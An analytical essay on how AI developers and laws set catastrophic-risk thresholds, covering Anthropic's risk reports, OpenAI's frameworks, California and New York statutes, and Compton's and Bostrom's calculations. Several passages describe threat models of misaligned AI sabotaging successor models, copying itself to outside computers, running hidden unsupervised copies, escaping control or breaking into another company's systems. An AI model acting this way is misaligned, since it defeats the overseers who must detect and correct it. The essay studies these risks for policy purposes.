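Irreversibility appears explicitly in one of version 3.4's four thresholds. That threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly commit sabotage leading to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds" of a later global catastrophe. For now, Anthropic sees the main danger inside AI companies, where a model that helps train its successor could tamper with the successor's goals or with the evidence about its safety.

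Sabotage can do immediate harm without killing anyone that day, by causing a lasting rise in the probability of a later disaster. Anthropic notes that "irreversible" here would generally mean "unnoticed", since people can repair damage they know about. Suppose the chance of a global catastrophe is 0.1% a year and an act of sabotage doubles it. If engineers find and fix the sabotage after one year, it has added 0.1 percentage points to the total risk. If nobody finds it for 50 years, it adds about 4.6 points, 46 times as much. A probability-weighted sum can therefore reflect permanence, as long as the analyst counts every year that the damage lasts.

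Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, uses a simpler calculation. Anthropic reasons that if sabotage made a catastrophe 50% more likely, the expected harm from sabotage would be about half that of the catastrophe risks themselves. The company says it sometimes estimates expected damages roughly and otherwise reasons informally about which threats would score highest. It also gives some extra priority to threats that are hard to detect early and respond to, which amounts to a concern about irreversibility.

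The August report goes further. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for that month has separate arguments for "reversible threats" and "irreversible threats" from misaligned models, meaning models whose reasoning a fully informed person would find unethical or otherwise clearly objectionable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the report at length. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the irreversible threats include a model copying itself onto outside computers and a hidden copy running inside the company without supervision. Anthropic defines risk as the total expected harm that its safeguards fail to prevent. For each kind of misalignment, that is:

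risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × fraction of the harm that safeguards do not prevent

Irreversibility mainly affects the last term. If staff discover reversible sabotage late, they can still undo much of it, so the fraction is small. If a model has already copied itself to computers that Anthropic does not control, discovering this late may prevent almost none of the harm. Mowshowitz accepts the formula as "an accounting identity" but does not know how anyone would measure its terms. He also calls Anthropic's argument that it could contain the damage from an escaped model "very hand-wavy". His objection matters because the claim that an irreversible threat is a low risk depends on catching it in time.

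### A cost-benefit test in two sentences

Anthropic does not distinguish between reversible and irreversible harm in the final step of its February report, the risk-benefit determination in section 6.3. The section is two sentences long. In one, Anthropic says that risks are low for each of its priority threats, with the caveat that its work may be speeding up AI development elsewhere. In the other, it says it believes its work so far passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because the work leaves the company able to do various things that might benefit the public.

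The determination does not estimate the benefits, mention that some of the harms would be permanent, or identify who would suffer them. Readers can work out some of this from the preceding 90 pages, which analyze each threat in turn. But the final comparison treats both sabotage that permanently raises the odds of a catastrophe and help with an already known chemical weapon simply as low risks.

In a separate section, Anthropic describes the benefits it expects from staying at the frontier. It could direct AI toward uses such as medicine and education, show that safety practices are affordable so that other developers copy them, and advise governments with more authority than it would otherwise have. Much of the public benefit therefore depends on Anthropic's own place in the market. This argument is not necessarily a cover for self-interest, since a careful company with influence could make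 everyone safer. But the same success also makes its owners rich, so the people making the judgment have a strong interest in the outcome. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic reached the same conclusion in August and comments that "they cannot be objective about this", though he sees merit in several of the benefits it lists.

The test also counts benefits of any size but only catastrophic harms. Anthropic uses "catastrophe" in its plain sense, for harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems. It deals with self-harm, users' delusions and other smaller-scale harms in other policies and research. The benefits include software tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous four weeks, as well as discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits.

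Anthropic says that it does not want to preserve its position "at all costs", but that losing it would mean losing a "hard-won, hard-to-replicate opportunity" to do good. This is an argument from irreversibility about the company's place at the frontier. Sunstein warns that irreversible losses often lie on both sides of a decision, so Anthropic is entitled to count this one. But it is far from equal to extinction. A company that falls behind may catch up, and if it does not, other people can still work on safety, but extinction would rule out both.

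Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's directors. If the decision relies heavily on the argument that other developers pose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the report. At least 200 employees see the full report.

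The people exposed to the risk have no vote and no right to be consulted. Anthropic promises an outside review whenever a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, and the trust can ask for one at other times, but the reviewers can only criticize, not stop a release. Anthropic thinks it would be best for third parties to judge every leading developer's safety arguments, possibly under national regulation. No such system exists yet, but it would give the public at least an indirect say.

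### How low is "low"?

In February Anthropic rated the risk from sabotage, and from help with known chemical and biological weapons, as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from automated research as "very low" and from help with novel weapons as "low", with substantial uncertainty. By August every rating was "low" or worse. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic thought its arguments about misaligned models probably still supported "very low", but chose "low" after recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also revised one of its February ratings for biological weapons from "very low" to "low", six months late.

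Neither phrase has a numerical definition, so readers can't use either one in an expected-value calculation. Anthropic did give numbers in August for one threat, the creation of a novel biological weapon far deadlier than COVID-19. By Mowshowitz's account, it put the chance that any one well-resourced group would attempt this at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1–10%, and the chance that someone would then use the weapon, or release it by accident, at 5–20% per decade. Its overall estimate was 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches those figures for ten such groups.

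Anthropic describes the whole sequence as "highly unlikely". If such a weapon killed 200 million people, roughly ten times common estimates of COVID-19's toll, the expected number of deaths per decade would be 10,000 at the bottom of the range and four million at the top. Anthropic's models would account for only part of these deaths. Even so, multiplying the probability by the death toll reveals a harm that the phrase "highly unlikely" obscures, as Kent's calculation did for the particle collider. But the estimate is too imprecise to settle much, since the top of the range is 400 times the bottom.

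A rating can also be wrong because a safeguard was not working. Anthropic uses automatic filters, called classifiers, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on conversations with contractors who were giving feedback on the models. The traffic was labeled as internal use. About 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges with the models during that time. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's main worry is that there may be similar gaps it has not found.

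The February report listed the filters among the company's protections even though the filters were still off for these contractors when it was published. The fixed limit had not prevented the mistake either, since version 2.2 was in force for most of that time. Both a fixed limit and a risk-benefit calculation fail if nobody checks that the safeguards they rely on are switched on.

### Five developers who each add a little

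Anthropic considers two measures of risk in its reports. Marginal risk is the danger its models add to what other developers' models already pose, while absolute risk is the whole danger from its own models, whatever anyone else does. In February, Anthropic measured absolute risk by asking how dangerous the industry would be if every developer had similar models and practices.

An example shows why the choice matters. Suppose five companies each offer a model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon. The terrorists try all five, and have a 90% chance of getting past each company's weak filters, independently of the others. If at least one model helps them, they have a 10% chance of causing a pandemic that kills ten million people. They will almost certainly get that help, so the expected toll is about a million deaths.

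One of the companies now works out its marginal risk. If it withdrew its model, the terrorists would still have four others to try, and expected deaths would fall by only 90. If the model saves 1,000 lives by speeding up medical research, it easily passes a cost-benefit test. But the other four companies can do the same calculation and get the same answer. Together the five models save 5,000 lives but cause about a million expected deaths, while the marginal risks the companies report add up to 450.

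| What the companies do | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| All five keep weak filters | 999,990 |
| One withdraws its model | 999,900 |
| One installs strong filters, which terrorists get past 1% of the time | 999,901 |
| All five install strong filters | 49,010 |

Each company has correctly calculated the effect of its own choice, but these calculations leave out the combined effect of all five choices. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference alone. Anthropic's February measure of absolute risk includes the combined effect, so it would give a figure of about a million for any of the five companies. Under version 3.4 of its scaling policy, Anthropic must acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk even if their marginal risk is small,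 but it may still go ahead.

The same table supports Anthropic's collective-action argument. If only one company installs strong filters, it prevents just 89 expected deaths. If those filters also blocked the medical research, the company would give up 1,000 lives to save 89. Nearly all the gain comes from getting all five companies to act, which is why Anthropic puts its toughest measures in the industry-wide list and campaigns for regulation.

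Anthropic's case for staying in the race depends on its influence over other developers. If the careful company's staying creates a 1% chance that all five companies adopt strong filters, it saves about 9,500 lives in expectation, far more than the 90 it would save by leaving. But if its presence also speeds up the others, so that terrorists who get help succeed 10.2% of the time instead of 10%, about 20,000 more people die in expectation. That is more than its influence and medical research together would save, so the company should leave. In the February report, Anthropic acknowledged that it could be accelerating other developers, and that it is not obvious whether acceleration raises or lowers the overall risk. Whether the careful company should stay may therefore depend on which of two effects is larger, when nobody knows how to measure either, and any of the five companies could believe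 that it is the careful one.

The argument is also weaker for a company that is setting the pace. In August Anthropic disclosed that it had an internal system, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than its best released model, and that it had no plans to release Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its next model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. The article quoted an analyst who thought Anthropic would probably be the first to build artificial general intelligence if the other companies slowed down and Anthropic did not pause internally.

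### Reaching the threshold for automated research

The policy's most far-reaching threshold concerns AI that takes over AI research. A company whose models improve their own successors could make years of progress in months, leaving little time to notice and correct a mistake. Under version 3.4, Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress, to two years' worth in one, plausibly because of automation and in a way that seems likely to bring further acceleration. Anthropic regards this as an early warning. The scenario it fears most, as Mowshowitz quotes it, is a year in which AI development scales up by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion.

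Anthropic's evidence that this was still far off was weak. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined the February report's claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic's models had already mastered most of the company's tests in this area, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating all of it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

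In August Anthropic raised its rating to "low" and said it was less confident than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. METR then got extensive access to the company's internal data and, on November 5, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The review was part of METR's wider assessment of how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the published review, but METR kept the right to disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

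Five days later Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the amended S-1, in which the company says it based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

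Version 2.2 had a similar threshold for models that could dramatically accelerate AI development. It required at least enough security to keep governments from stealing the model's weights, and Anthropic had to specify the full set of safeguards before training or deploying such a model. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's security was still at ASL-3 in August, and the company treated attacks by nation-states as out of scope. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to strengthen its security to the required level first.

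Under version 3.4, Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, keep and analyze comprehensive logs of its AI development, test its models' goals and its safeguards more thoroughly, and publish a risk report with at least one outside review. Security against governments is now on the industry-wide list, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. The announcement may bring Anthropic closer to a duty to delay, since the company now expects to cross the threshold for a "highly capable" model. But that duty applies only if Anthropic has good evidence that no competitor will soon follow, or that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures.

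Anthropic (2026) clarified in version 3.1 of the policy that it can still choose to stop when the policy does not require it. It used some of that freedom on November 30, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Dario Amodei announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which defends both slowing down and continuing to compete. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how developers act, and that a careful company can lower it for the whole industry. He still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might develop the technology first,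 but he wants laws that set "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. These laws would bring back fixed limits and apply them to every developer covered, instead of only to a company that volunteered.

A single company can pause general release more easily than development, because it can keep improving its models while it waits. But a pause on release leaves much of the danger in place. Anthropic expects the risk of irreversible sabotage to arise first inside AI companies, from models their own staff are using.

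## Limits set in deaths, dollars and probabilities

Only governments could impose the speed limits that Amodei wants on every developer. California and New York have already passed laws for the companies that build the most powerful models, and both define a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage. Neither law sets a numerical probability of catastrophe at which a company has to stop.

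### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers "frontier models", general-purpose AI models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A "catastrophic risk" under the law is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on such a model, or its storage, use or release, will materially contribute to a disaster of that size. All the harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

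- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

SB 53 excludes harm from information that people could already find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. So in the example of the five developers with weak filters, no company could excuse its model by arguing that terrorists would get the same help from the other four.

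The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, originally defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damage, whether or not it came from a single incident. It also banned developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed those changes in March 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

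The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's definition almost word for word. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the switch from "critical harm" to "catastrophic risk". The new definition halves the required number of victims but counts only those from a single incident. The new text also drops the ban on deployment and cuts the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

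California also changed its threshold, from more than 100 people in an earlier draft of SB 53, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, to more than 50 by September 2025. Starting in 2027, a state agency must recommend each year whether to update several of the law's definitions, but the definition of "catastrophic risk," which sets the threshold, is not one of them. The law's alternative threshold of $1 billion is not linked to inflation, so it will slowly fall in real terms while the other stays at 50 people.

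### What falls below the line

The following table applies California's definition to six imaginary cases. In each one, the model does at least one of the three things on the list.

| What happens | Large enough to be catastrophic? |
|---|---|
| 1,000 people die in 1,000 separate incidents | No |
| 50 people die in one incident | No |
| 50 people die and the same incident destroys $900 million of property | No |
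| 51 people are seriously injured and all recover | Yes |
| A cyberattack does $1.1 billion of damage, which insurers repay in full | Yes |
| Everyone on Earth dies | Yes |

The first case could easily arise with a widely used product. If a chatbot had a billion users and raised each one's annual risk of death by one in a million, it would kill about 1,000 people a year, but no single incident would come near the threshold. Those deaths would probably not meet the test of what the model did, either. The same goes for a medical system that led supervised doctors to give thousands of patients the wrong dose, because it would not have helped anyone build a weapon, committed a crime on its own or escaped anyone's control.

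The line also puts very different harms in the same category. A billion-dollar loss may be both reversible and compensable, since engineers can restore computers from backups and insurers can pay for the interruption, but fifty-one deaths can be neither reversed nor compensated. Extinction falls into the same category too, although the law doesn't stop developers from setting their own stricter tiers for larger disasters.

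SB 53 covers some smaller harms through its reporting rules. A developer must tell the state within 15 days if unauthorized access to a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, kills or injures even one person. New York allows 72 hours. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These requirements depend on harm to people, not property, so a theft of weights that cost $900 million but hurt nobody would not trigger them.

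### Why the line is not a price

California's thresholds of 50 people and a billion dollars are separate triggers, and legislators could set both without deciding how much money a life is worth. Dividing a billion dollars by 50 people gives $20 million each, which is not far from the $14.2 million that the US Transportation Department uses as the value of a statistical life. But if $20 million were California's price for a life, that price would have doubled when legislators changed 100 people to 50, and nobody was revaluing lives at the time.

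These numbers determine which risks a company must plan for, but they don't set a price at which causing the harm becomes acceptable. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, and normally send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use every three months. A developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation for missing documents, false statements or failing to follow its framework. The fine does not compensate for deaths, and victims keep whatever rights other laws give them.

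SB 53 does not forbid a company from releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk. The law requires a company to follow its own framework, even if that framework lets it accept such risks for the sake of the benefits, as Anthropic's now does. The law's numerical threshold therefore determines which harms are counted, but the company decides how to weigh them against the benefits.

Both states also provide that a fall in the value of shares, the loss that matters most in a prospectus, does not count as damage to property.

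### OpenAI's two definitions

OpenAI sets much higher thresholds than California. Its main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" only $200 billion, these thresholds are 40 and 200 times California's. OpenAI says it chose a high bar so that the worst risks would get the attention they deserve, and that other parts of its safety work deal with smaller harms.

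OpenAI's framework has an explicit test for irreversibility. OpenAI closely tracks a dangerous ability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new and "instantaneous or irremediable". A harm meets the last criterion if people would feel it at once, or if it would be inevitable because nobody has a feasible way to remedy it. A sudden harm therefore qualifies even if people can repair it afterward. So the test depends mostly on whether anyone would have time to intervene, and much less on whether the victims could ever recover.

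Three kinds of ability passed all five tests in 2025: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. One reason OpenAI gave for tracking self-improvement was that the harm would be irremediable, because rapid acceleration in AI abilities would be hard to follow and could have severe, hard-to-predict consequences. OpenAI moved political persuasion out of the framework because it did not pass all five tests.

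After this selection, OpenAI bases its limits on a model's abilities instead of on deaths. A model with "High" ability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. A model with "Critical" ability also needs them during development, and OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified those safeguards. It can relax its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, but it must say so publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

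In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy the new laws. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes the risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident. The document notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, and OpenAI's announcement calls that older framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. An accident that killed 500 people would therefore be a catastrophe under the *Frontier Governance Framework* but not a severe harm under the Preparedness Framework.

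In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the framework's Critical level. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model called Astra. Eleven days later, it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

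OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold and suspended much of its work on Astra until that work could meet a tougher security standard. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The threshold led OpenAI to slow down, but the company had to work out much of its response after the model existed, which a limit set in advance should prevent.

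### Acceptable risk in Europe

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign must define "risk tiers" for each systemic risk, mainly in terms of what a model can do, and include a safety margin. They may go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable, and must explain how they reached that judgment. The EU does not define a catastrophe by a number of deaths, and the Code does not specify how likely a given harm must be for the risk to be unacceptable.

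The Code refers to reversibility in two places. Its list of features that help to identify a systemic risk includes harm that would be difficult or impossible to reverse. Its timetable for reporting serious incidents gives developers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure but ten days to report a death, though a single death is enough to require a report. The Code's test for whether a risk is acceptable sets no lower tolerance for permanent harm. Under the Code, as under OpenAI's framework, irreversibility therefore affects which risks developers examine but not how much risk they accept.

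OpenAI's governance framework, which is also its public summary under the Code, shows how a company can fill this gap. OpenAI sets three tiers of model ability for each of three risks: cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, and to record the conditions under which its justification might no longer hold. It sets no tiers for harmful manipulation, which it thinks is better handled by monitoring after release. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of the other three risks, but the framework sets no numerical limit on probability.

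### Three in a million

A well-known probability limit comes from the Manhattan Project. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere by making nitrogen nuclei fuse. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, who ran the project's research on chain reactions. In an interview published by the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959, Compton recalled deciding not to proceed if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million. By Buck's account, the calculated chance was slightly lower.

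Compton's reported reasoning depended on the fact that extinction is irreversible. He told Buck it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Nazi rule would have been monstrous, but people might one day have overthrown it.

The number is doubtful. Hans Bethe, who had checked Teller's idea, insisted in 1976 that ignition was impossible and had never been a matter of probabilities. A 1946 technical report by Teller and two colleagues gives a margin of safety rather than a probability, by comparing how fast burning air would gain energy with how fast it would lose it.

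A limit of three in a million is also surprisingly loose. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so it allowed up to 6,900 expected deaths, and with today's population it would allow 24,000.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, revived the idea in 2025 with three of his students, Joshua Engels, David Baek and Subhash Kantamneni. They urged AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of an extremely powerful AI. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, they tested how well weaker AI models can supervise stronger ones in four games, and rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess. Supervisors rated 400 points below the stronger model succeeded about 52% of the time in a debate, but only 9–14% of the time in the other three games, including one about finding a hidden flaw in computer code. Tegmark put the Compton constant at more than 90%.

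The experiments show only that one kind of supervision often fails when the gap in ability is large. Estimating the probability of losing control of the world also requires assumptions about how large the gap will be, what other safeguards people will use and what a model would do if it got free. Tegmark's 90% includes his judgment about all three. Companies would still need to choose a limit to compare the constant with, although any sensible limit would be far below 90%.

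### Curves that combine deaths and probabilities

Safety regulators in other industries have long set limits that specify both a number of deaths and a probability. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed treating the risk of an industrial accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated chance was above 1 in 5,000 a year. California's law uses almost the same number of victims but describes the risk as "foreseeable and material" instead of giving a frequency.

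Engineers extend such a point into a line with a frequency-number (F-N) curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, *N*, and the vertical axis shows *F*, the expected number of accidents per year at a plant that kill *N* or more people. A regulator draws a limit, usually of the form *F* = *C*/*N*ᵃ, and the plant's curve has to stay below it. *C* sets how strict the limit is overall, and the exponent *a* sets how steeply it falls as accidents get larger.

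Suppose a regulator tolerates an accident that kills one person once in 1,000 years. The table shows how often it would then tolerate larger accidents. The Netherlands has used the steeper line at hazardous plants for accidents that kill ten or more people.

| Deaths in the accident | Limit if *a* = 1 | Limit if *a* = 2 | Expected deaths per year at the steeper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 1,000 years | 0.001 |
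| 10 | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 100,000 years | 0.0001 |
| 100 | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 10 million years | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | Once in 1 million years | Once in 1 billion years | 0.000001 |

When *a* is 1, an accident that is ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare, so one accident killing 1,000 people counts the same as 1,000 accidents killing one person each. When *a* is 2, an accident that is ten times as deadly must be 100 times as rare. One accident killing 1,000 people then counts as much as a million accidents killing one person each, or 1,000 times as much as 1,000 separate deaths.

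A large accident may be worse than the same number of separate deaths, since it can wipe out a town or overwhelm its hospitals. But the steeper line, read as a statement of what matters, implies that it is better to let nearly a million people die one at a time than to let 1,000 die together. Hardly anyone would accept that if the deaths were certain. The line is easier to defend as a rough check on plants that could cause a disaster.

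Even as a check, it can give strange results. Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander argued in 1997 that judging plants by whether they cross such a line leads to unreasonable decisions. Under the gentler limit in the table, a plant fails if its only possible accident kills 100 people and happens 1.1 times in 100,000 years, which works out to 0.0011 expected deaths a year. A second plant that sits exactly on the limit at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths passes, although it has 0.0037 expected deaths a year and could kill ten times as many people at once.

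F-N curves would still cover small fatal accidents that the AI laws miss, because a curve that starts at one death includes every fatal accident. The chatbot that kills 1,000 users a year in separate incidents would exceed the limit in the table by a factor of a million. Regulators usually add a limit on any one person's risk of death, so that a plant can't satisfy the curve by concentrating the risk on its nearest neighbours. The British limit for members of the public is 1 in 10,000 a year.

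The curve doesn't account for whether a harm is permanent. If we extend the British limit to eight billion deaths with *a* equal to 1, it allows extinction about once in 800 billion years. This is over two million times stricter than Compton's three in a million. But it treats extinction as an industrial accident with more deaths, and so ignores future generations and the fact that nobody would be left to improve the safety rules.

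### What "negligible" can hide

In a critique of the collider assessments, Kent applied the same arithmetic to a risk that physicists had called safe and got 120 expected deaths. The physicists at Brookhaven had produced several bounds of their own, the most cautious of which allowed up to 60,000 expected deaths. They had theoretical reasons to think the true risk was zero, but they and others had at first suggested that the bounds alone were reassuring enough.

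Kent then asked what limit on the risk of catastrophe would be consistent with how governments already protect people from radiation. His answer was no more than about one in a million billion per year, even if future generations counted for nothing. The bound that physicists had called safe, two in a hundred million over ten years, is about two million times higher per year.

Multiplying the probability of extinction by the population also clarifies terms such as "acceptable", "low" and "sufficiently minimized". If a company considers a one-in-a-million chance of extinction acceptable, it accepts 8,000 expected deaths. It may have good reasons, such as saving enough lives in return, but it then has to state them. Kent also recommended agreeing on acceptable limits before anyone proposes a risky experiment and involving experts who have no stake in it, but AI companies have mostly done neither.

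### Who could supply the probabilities?

A numerical limit is useful only if someone can estimate the risk. Engineers can work out a valve's failure rate from the records of thousands of similar valves, then combine the rates for a plant's parts to estimate the risk of the whole plant. Nobody has records of how often superhuman AI systems escape. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety arguments like those used for aircraft and reactors an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI because unexpected complexity emerges at each new level of ability.

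One substitute is to ask people. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median "superforecaster", someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions, put it at 0.38%. The two groups debated for months, but their estimates hardly converged. Their disagreement doesn't affect whether the risk exceeds Compton's limit, because even the lower estimate, spread equally over the years to 2100, is about 16 times the limit each year.

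Rough estimates like these may be enough to show that a risk is over a limit, but they can't show that it is under one. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained part of the reason in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). When a safety argument yields a tiny probability, the chance that the argument is wrong may be far larger. Suppose a developer calculates that its model has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. If the calculation has a one-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake, and the risk would be 1% in that case, the overall risk is about one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the calculated figure and more than three times Compton's limit, and making the original calculation more precise would barely change it.

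*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), by the GovAI researchers Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, recommends that companies first decide how much risk is too much, for example by capping how far a model may raise the probability of a given amount of damage. Companies would use that limit to set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds, which they can test. The researchers thought regulators were best suited to set the underlying risk limits. Their approach would at least make companies state what level of risk their capability thresholds are meant to prevent, so that outsiders could dispute it.

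Developers know the most about their models but have the most to gain from a low estimate of the probability of a catastrophe. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, to give a new profession time to grow. The final law only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors. New York is setting up an office inside its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises insurers, and will charge the developers for the office's costs. The office will review incident reports, but it has no duty to estimate that probability.

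Better estimates would need records of near misses, which happen far more often than disasters. New York's original act would have required developers to report a model acting on its own or an escape of its weights, even if nobody was hurt, if there was clear evidence that the event increased the risk of critical harm. Under the current laws, developers generally have to report an escape that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion of damage only if the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. California will publish its first summary of reported incidents, without the companies' names, in 2027, and New York will follow in 2028.

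## Bostrom's calculation of how much extinction risk is worth taking

Arthur Compton reportedly would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the atomic bomb would destroy the Earth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has calculated that building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could lengthen the average life even if it had almost a 97% chance of killing everyone. The result surprised many of his readers because he helped found the study of human extinction and wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), an influential book about the dangers of AI.

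Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts from the fact that people will also die without superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves radically. He thinks a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure diseases and reverse aging. He therefore compares AI development to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

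In his calculation, Bostrom counts only the effects on people who already exist, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view. He leaves out everyone who might be born later and defers their interests to future work.

### Where the 97% comes from

Bostrom supposes that people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age of a little over 30. He assumes that after a successful launch, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country for life. That rate is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

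If the launch kills everyone with probability *p*, people can expect (1 − *p*) × 1,400 more years on average. Launching beats never launching if this is more than 40:

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40, so *p* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

At a risk of 97%, people have a 3% chance of 1,400 years and a 97% chance of none, for an average of 42 years. If success gave them 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. That is still about 100,000 times Compton's limit.

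This is an expected-value calculation with years of life as the values. It counts extinction only as the loss of each living person's remaining years, so the permanence of extinction adds nothing to the total. The calculation also includes no outcome worse than death. Some of Bostrom's critics fear a future in which a few people use superintelligence to dominate everyone else forever. If life in that future were as bad as life after a success is good, each percentage point of probability of that future would cancel one percentage point of probability of success.

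### When waiting pays

Nobody has to choose between launching now and never launching. In Bostrom's next model, safety research cuts the risk of a launch by a fixed percentage each year, while people go on dying of other causes. Waiting pays until the risk has fallen to

*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

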